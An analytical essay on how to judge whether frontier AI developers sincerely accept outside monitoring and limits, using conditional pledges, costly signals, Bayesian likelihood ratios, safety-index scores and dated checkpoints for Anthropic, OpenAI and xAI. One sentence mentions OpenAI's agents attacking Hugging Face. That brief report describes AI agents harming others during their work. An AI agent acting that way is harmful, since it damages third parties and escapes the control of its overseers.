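A company that sincerely makes a conditional pledge would define the condition, so whether it does is useful evidence. "We will slow down if others do" leaves open which others, by how much, and who decides. A company could instead say, "We will cap the computing power of our training runs at a stated level once OpenAI, Google and Meta sign the same text, and an outside body will check." Outsiders could then tell when the condition had been met.

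Better still, Northlake could sign first, using a contract that limits its training only once three named rivals also sign. Several American states have passed a law that works this way. It would give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined. Each state commits in advance and risks nothing by joining early. A company that didn't want the limit would avoid such a contract, because its rivals might sign and put the limit into effect. No frontier developer is known to have signed one.

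A company that sincerely offers to accept a limit if its competitors do would help bring that about by supporting bills that bind every company, and it would not fund campaigns to defeat the lawmakers who wrote them. It would also adopt whatever parts of the limit it could keep to without its competitors.

Anthropic did some of that last part on 30 November. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

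But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If Northlake finished a new frontier model every 90 days, the newest one would work on its successor for 76 of those days under a 14-day wait and for none of them under a 90-day wait. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, though Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

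The delay in training looks like the bigger sacrifice. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Amodei is probably right, since the leading companies are a few months apart. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence of how many customers the company will lose to the delay, but it does count against the claim that investors won't tolerate caution.

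No other frontier developer has announced a comparable wait. Altman's and Musk's support in September could be as sincere as Amodei's, but they have given up less for it so far.

### Rules that suit the company that proposes them

Critics say large companies support such rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply with them. In July, David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to suppress competition from freely downloadable models. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition."

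The arithmetic behind the general charge is sound. A $2 million yearly audit is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 4% for one that earns $50 million. The state laws mostly address this by reserving heavier duties for large developers, and, according to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare companies that aren't at the frontier. Khan still sees a problem for companies near the cutoff. In its blueprint, OpenAI also promises to protect startups, but it doesn't specify the cutoff or who would pay for the tests, so a growing company could meet what Khan calls a "tollbooth" just as it starts to compete.

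A rule can also favour the company that proposes it over rivals of the same size. Anthropic had already promised to take in embedded evaluators when Amodei asked governments to require them of everyone, so the requirement would have demanded little change from Anthropic and more from its competitors. His request is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept limits on its own development, though the rule may still be a good one. His support for a power to block models is stronger evidence, because Anthropic's own models are among the most likely to trigger it.

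*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei arguing that a company which obeys the new rules should still be liable when it fails to take reasonable care, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would have asked for immunity when it complies and for limits on stricter state laws.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks even a sincere executive is the wrong person to design these rules. He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He shares Gyges's objection to the comparison with bank examiners, and adds that evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its employees' pay will eventually apply for jobs there.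 He would rather have existing agencies enforce the law aggressively. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

Karpf is right about who should decide, and he has good reason to expect revisions because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. His objection fits the September essay better than the November one, which calls for laws that would take some decisions away from Anthropic. Legislators can use a company's draft without trusting the company, as long as someone else writes the definitions.

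Anthropic's position has already had one awkward test. On 10 June Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models. Two days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the company protested that the order was disproportionate. The two positions are compatible, because Amodei had asked for outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, and as far as outsiders could tell, the order came with neither. But a company can support a power in principle and still object to every use of it. Anthropic's position will be easier to judge when a government blocks one of its models after a proper test, publishes its reasons, and the company still disagrees.

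## Weighing the indicators: a worked assessment

The evidence about a single company can be mixed. Anthropic supports a government power to block dangerous models, but it has dropped its own promise to pause. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, but nobody outside the company knows whether it ever has. A reader has to decide how much each fact should count to reach an overall judgement.

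### Talk, signals and commitments

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. "We welcome oversight" is an example, because Northlake's chief executive could say it in an interview while planning to oppose every bill that would create oversight.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence worked out when an observer can learn more than that from an action. In his simplest example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but the employer can't see who is who. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but a year of it costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to people with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Able workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they go to school. The others would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't go, and employers can tell the two groups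 apart.

The signal works because sending it is worse for a company unwilling to accept outside limits than for a willing one. A large expense alone wouldn't be enough. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI rules, and the same gift would have cost an unwilling company the same amount. But the chance that the group succeeds would deter the unwilling company.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling studied how people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it can't retreat. If a developer has actually given up a choice, outsiders need to know much less about its motives. A contract that let the UK AI Security Institute hold back Northlake's next release would still work if Northlake's managers came to regret signing it.

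### How much an indicator is worth

Let "willing" mean that Northlake would let an outside body delay its most important model by three months, as long as its rivals accepted the same rule. "Unwilling" means that it would refuse even then. An indicator is worth the ratio of two probabilities:

odds after = odds before × P(indicator if willing) / P(indicator if unwilling)

This is Bayes' rule written in odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The probabilities in the following examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

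Suppose a reader puts the chance that Northlake would accept outside monitoring that limits its own development at 30%, and Northlake then signs a safety pledge. If 95% of willing companies and 90% of unwilling ones would sign, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the reader's estimate rises to 31%.

Suppose instead that Northlake gives up its veto over what its evaluators publish. If 60% of willing companies would do this and only 20% of unwilling ones, the odds triple, and the estimate rises from 30% to about 56%.

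The figure most open to dispute is the 20% of unwilling companies assumed to give up the veto. An unwilling company might do so because its evaluators see too little to embarrass it, or because a large customer insists. If 40% of unwilling companies would give it up, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the estimate reaches only 39%. A reader who can't say why an unwilling company would keep the veto should use a ratio close to 1.

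The rule also works when an indicator is missing. If Northlake refused to sign the popular pledge, the ratio would be 0.05 / 0.10, and the estimate would drop from 30% to 18%. So when almost every company signs a pledge, refusing can be stronger evidence than signing. But this result is sensitive to small changes in the assumed signing rates. If 92% of willing companies would sign, instead of 95%, the same refusal would lower the estimate only to 26%.

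### Indicators that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios for everything a company has done is correct only if each indicator adds information the others didn't already provide.

Suppose Northlake hosts evaluators, publishes incident reports and answers researchers' questions. It may do all three because of a single decision to be open, perhaps made to please its customers. Say that 80% of willing companies and 40% of unwilling ones have made that decision, and that an open company has a 90% chance of doing each of the three things, while a closed one has a 10% chance.

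The correct calculation uses the probability of seeing all three indicators together, which is 0.583 for a willing company and 0.292 for an unwilling one. The ratio is 2.0, which raises the estimate from 30% to 46%. Multiplying the indicators' separate ratios, each 0.74 / 0.42 or about 1.8, would give about 5.5 and raise the estimate too far, to 70%.

Any number of signs of openness beyond the first three would hardly help, because all of them together can show only that the company is open, and openness is worth a factor of 2 in this example.

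The scores for the 2023 White House commitments probably include an example of this. Wang and colleagues found that the six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Three of their 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies or through a forum, so joining the Frontier Model Forum could by itself earn a company up to three points.

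To avoid double counting, an assessor can group indicators by their likely cause and count each group once. A new kind of evidence, such as how a company lobbies, is more useful than another example of openness.

### Ten things to look for

| What to look for | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | How a company could fake it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A promise that outsiders can check | It names a date, an outside body and a consequence | "Where appropriate", "aim to" | Define "frontier" or "major" so that its own models don't count |
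| Promises kept under pressure | It held up a launch to keep its word | Documents published on time | Rewrite the rule shortly before it applies |
| Access | Evaluators choose which internal records to examine | Tests of the public product | Hand over a huge set of files that it has selected |
| Control of publication | Evaluators decide, and an outsider rules on redactions | Evaluators can publish conclusions but not the evidence | Leave the conclusion in and remove the means of testing it |
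| Choice and payment of evaluators | An outside body assigns and pays them | The company chooses them but pays no fee | Reward them through a separate business deal |
| Stopping power | An outsider can block training, internal use or release | An advisory board | Give the power to people whom the managers can replace |
| Response to bad findings | A finding delays a valuable model | A cheap repair, on schedule | Credit safety for a delay that engineers had already caused |
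| Incidents | It reports them before outsiders find them | A long report after someone has exposed it | Publish many small cases and hold back the serious one |
| Lobbying | It backs a strict bill that could pass | A general call for regulation | Support the bill in public and fund its opponents |
| Conditional commitments | A signed text names the rivals and the limit | "We will if others do" | Choose a condition that nobody can meet |

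The last row has an example from mid-2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that such a pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at once on identical terms that others could verify. The proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A sincere company might also set conditions this demanding, but an unwilling one could make the same offer at little risk.

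### Three developers on the same scale

Anthropic and OpenAI have left the most evidence. xAI is a useful third case because so many of its entries are blank.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable promise | Signed the White House accord; calls its own safety roadmap "not hard commitments" | Signed the accord; can relax its framework if a rival releases a high-risk system | Signed the accord |
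| Promises under pressure | Built the safeguards it had promised; dropped its promise to pause | Met the Seoul deadline; released GPT-4.1 without a safety report | Missed its own deadline for a framework; released Grok 4 without a safety report |
| Access | Six METR staff in its offices | Short visits and tests by METR | Agreed to government testing; the rest is unknown |
| Publication | METR controls its conclusions; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Could redact the Hugging Face investigation, and removed little that mattered | Unknown |
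| Choice and payment | Chooses its evaluators; METR takes free tokens but no fee | The same, with free credits | Unknown |
| Stopping power | A trust can elect directors; no known use against a model | A committee can halt a release; unknown whether it has | Elon Musk controls the votes |
| Bad findings | Postponed training by its own choice; unknown whether an evaluator has ever caused a delay | Shut down a research model by its own choice; the same unknown | Unknown for safety findings |
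| Incidents | Reported four break-ins; terms of METR's investigation unknown | Published 19 cases, after outsiders had exposed others | Unknown |
| Lobbying | Wants a power to block models, in outline | Wants testing without such a power | Musk backed SB 1047; xAI later sued over a different California law |
| Conditional commitment | No signed text | No signed text | No signed text |

None of the three companies has strong evidence in the rows on publication, payment or conditional commitments. OpenAI comes closest on stopping power because of its safety committee.

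Two reasonable people could interpret the Anthropic column very differently. In the next table, both start at 30%, and the ratios are again illustrative.

| Evidence about Anthropic | Sympathetic reader | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep access, with heavy redaction | 2 | 1.3 |
| Support for a power to block its models | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Dropped promise to pause | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Six-week delay that it imposed on itself | 1.5 | 1.1 |
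| All four multiplied | 6 | 0.86 |
| Estimate | 72% | 27% |

Multiplying is itself questionable because the access, the delay and the support for a law might all come from one strategy of looking responsible before a share sale, or from one sincere worry about losing control of a model. Either way, the sympathetic reader's 72% is probably too high.

The two readers disagree most about lobbying. The sceptic thinks a company risks little by praising an outline that Congress hasn't taken up. Both readers could learn much more from how Anthropic responds to a bill that includes the power to block training and has the votes to pass than from another month of evidence about access.

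### When openness counts against a company

The sceptic's estimate for Anthropic, 27%, is lower than the 30% everyone started from. Northlake's rival Eastmoor publishes nothing, so it has no redactions to criticise and no promise to drop. It would be a mistake to leave Eastmoor at 30% for that reason and conclude that it is the more willing of the two.

But Eastmoor's managers keep every decision to themselves, which is also evidence. If willing companies are half as likely as unwilling ones to do this, Eastmoor's estimate should fall to 18%. To be fair, an assessor should ask both companies the same question, such as whether anyone outside management can stop a training run today. The same answer should get the same likelihood ratio, even if one company's answer comes from a published policy and the other's from the lack of one.

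A blank counts against a company only if the company could easily have filled it. For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute sent nine developers a survey, and five returned it. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Answering a survey takes little effort, so this counts slightly against xAI, but it is evidence about disclosure and only indirectly about whether xAI accepts limits.

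### What the published ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. For the summer edition, its staff collected company documents, news reports and survey answers until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible grade is 4.3.

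*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores only the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

| | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
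| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it scores | Public record and survey answers | Written safety frameworks | Disclosures about the 2023 commitments |
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 83% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 80% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | Not scored |

Anthropic's scores of 83% and 34% are compatible, because the first measures how much the company disclosed about some loose promises and the second measures its framework against an ideal that no company has reached. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind on frameworks, although the institute rates it well below. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's text is more explicit while Google's leaves more to discretion, and that other ratings also count things like safety research.

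The institute's grade mostly measures disclosure and safety work. Ten of its indicators are about sharing information, and only a few concern who can overrule management. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, and that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Its indicators also include answering the institute's survey and endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's campaign, regardless of how it treats evaluators.

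The reviewers' comments are more useful for judging constraint than the grades are. They report that:

- OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body
- nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes
- Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment
- xAI's framework doesn't say who decides

They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside tests fitted in with its internal use of a model. It said testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

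The SaferAI scores come closer to the question, because a company earns credit for putting a limit in writing. On risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 11%. But Stelling and colleagues score whether a commitment exists, not its quality or whether the company keeps it, so a framework could earn credit for an outside audit by a firm with no relevant expertise. Their scores for Anthropic also cover its May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

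Their notes on xAI contain a better indicator than its score. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. A company willing to accept limits might have replaced the thresholds with better ones, but one would expect an unwilling company to remove them soon after a model exceeded them, as xAI did.

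Readers should not treat the two ratings as separate confirmations. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses SaferAI's evidence, so an error in that evidence could lower a company's standing in both. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its own ranking, and disclosed this.)

Anyone using these ratings should pick out the few findings that concern power and assign each a ratio. An overall grade can't replace these ratios because it could rise for unrelated reasons, such as better watermarking.

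### Unable or unwilling

A low score can also mean that nobody yet knows how to do what the rating requires, so it is more useful to compare a company's practices with what similar companies already do.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied its best competitor's practice on each criterion, while the median company scored 18%. On governance, the figures were 75% and 20%. So most companies could score far higher by copying rules that a competitor has already written, such as a rule to appoint an executive responsible for risk. A large developer that doesn't do this is probably choosing not to, although the reason may be inertia.

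The gap is much smaller for risk analysis, where a company that copied the best practices would score 28%, against a median of 17%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A developer that gives no figure for acceptable risk may be evasive, or it may have no sound method for producing one.

How much a refusal reveals also depends on the company's size. Anthropic has shown that a large developer can host six evaluators, so Google and Meta can hardly say that it is impossible. A laboratory with 60 employees could honestly say so, but it could still host one evaluator for two weeks or share a team with other small companies. What it offers instead of the full arrangement is better evidence of its willingness to be monitored than its refusal is.

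### Promises that have not cost anything yet

Northlake's first five safety reports were ready before launch, so publishing them delayed nothing. A company unwilling to accept limits on its development would have been about as likely to publish them as a willing one, so the likelihood ratio for all five together is about 1.

Waiting for the sixth could let a rival launch first. If 70% of willing companies would wait but only 20% of unwilling ones would, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, and a single decision to wait raises the estimated probability that a company is willing from 30% to 60%.

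By this standard, most of the arrangements made in autumn 2026 are untested. No embedded evaluator is known to have delayed a model, and no board committee under the White House accord has yet had to review anything. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer grades six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the grades don't account for the government forcing that model offline or OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also predates these events.

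A company's commitment to accept outside monitoring may be sound even if it has never been tested, but the company can't cite the absence of problems as proof.

### Dates to check

People who interpret an event only after it happens tend to find that it confirms what they already thought, so the table lists in advance what each outcome would mean. The probabilities are rough guesses as of early December 2026.

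| When | What to check | Chance | If it happens | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 December 2026 | Anthropic lets Liam Byrne's committee read METR's unredacted report in confidence | 20% | Good evidence for Anthropic, since no law forces it | Its objection goes beyond publication |
| 31 December 2026 | At least five of the accord's six signers have named an outside auditor | 50% | Weak evidence, because they promised to hire one | Counts against each company that won't give a name |
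| 31 December 2026 | At least one signer publishes a scope that lets the auditor examine internal models | 15% | Strong evidence for that company | Very little, because none of them promised it |
| 31 January 2027 | All six say that their independent directors have met and reviewed compliance | 60% | Weak evidence | A bad sign, because the promise was so easy |
| 31 January 2027 | A signer reports that its directors delayed or changed a project | 5% | Strong evidence, if the project was valuable | Very little, because boards rarely publish such decisions |
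| First quarter of 2027 | Every large developer that New York's RAISE Act covers files its disclosure statement | 90% | Nothing about willingness, because the law requires it | A company is late, or is contesting the law |
| First quarter of 2027 | No large developer removes a number or deadline from its framework once New York can enforce it | 50% | Moderate evidence that they meant the old text | Counts against any company that can't explain the change |
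| During 2028 | At least one of the first Illinois audits reports a material breach | 40% | The auditor was willing to report bad news | Either compliance was good or the auditors were timid |

The auditors are the best early test because companies have a lot of freedom in how they meet the deadline Stan reported. If 90% of willing companies and 70% of unwilling ones would name their auditor, naming one multiplies the odds that a company is willing by only 1.3, while refusing cuts those odds to a third. If 30% of willing companies and 5% of unwilling ones would publish a scope that includes internal models, publishing one multiplies the odds by 6.

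The terms of an auditor's contract matter more than the auditor's name. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want the auditor to define the criteria, not just confirm the company's own. The board should get the full, unredacted report, and in some cases so should a regulator. In December, a company could publish a contract with all of these terms without revealing trade secrets.

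A company might have a good reason to remove a number from its framework, such as a switch from a fixed period of outside testing to continuous testing. The new text should then contain something equally easy to check.

The Illinois audits will be the hardest to interpret. If every report is favourable, readers won't know whether the companies behaved well or the auditors wanted to keep their clients. Illinois could find out by having a second team repeat a few randomly chosen audits, as the technicians did at the factories in Gujarat. If a developer supported these checks before knowing the results, that would be better evidence that it accepts outside monitoring than a favourable report would be.
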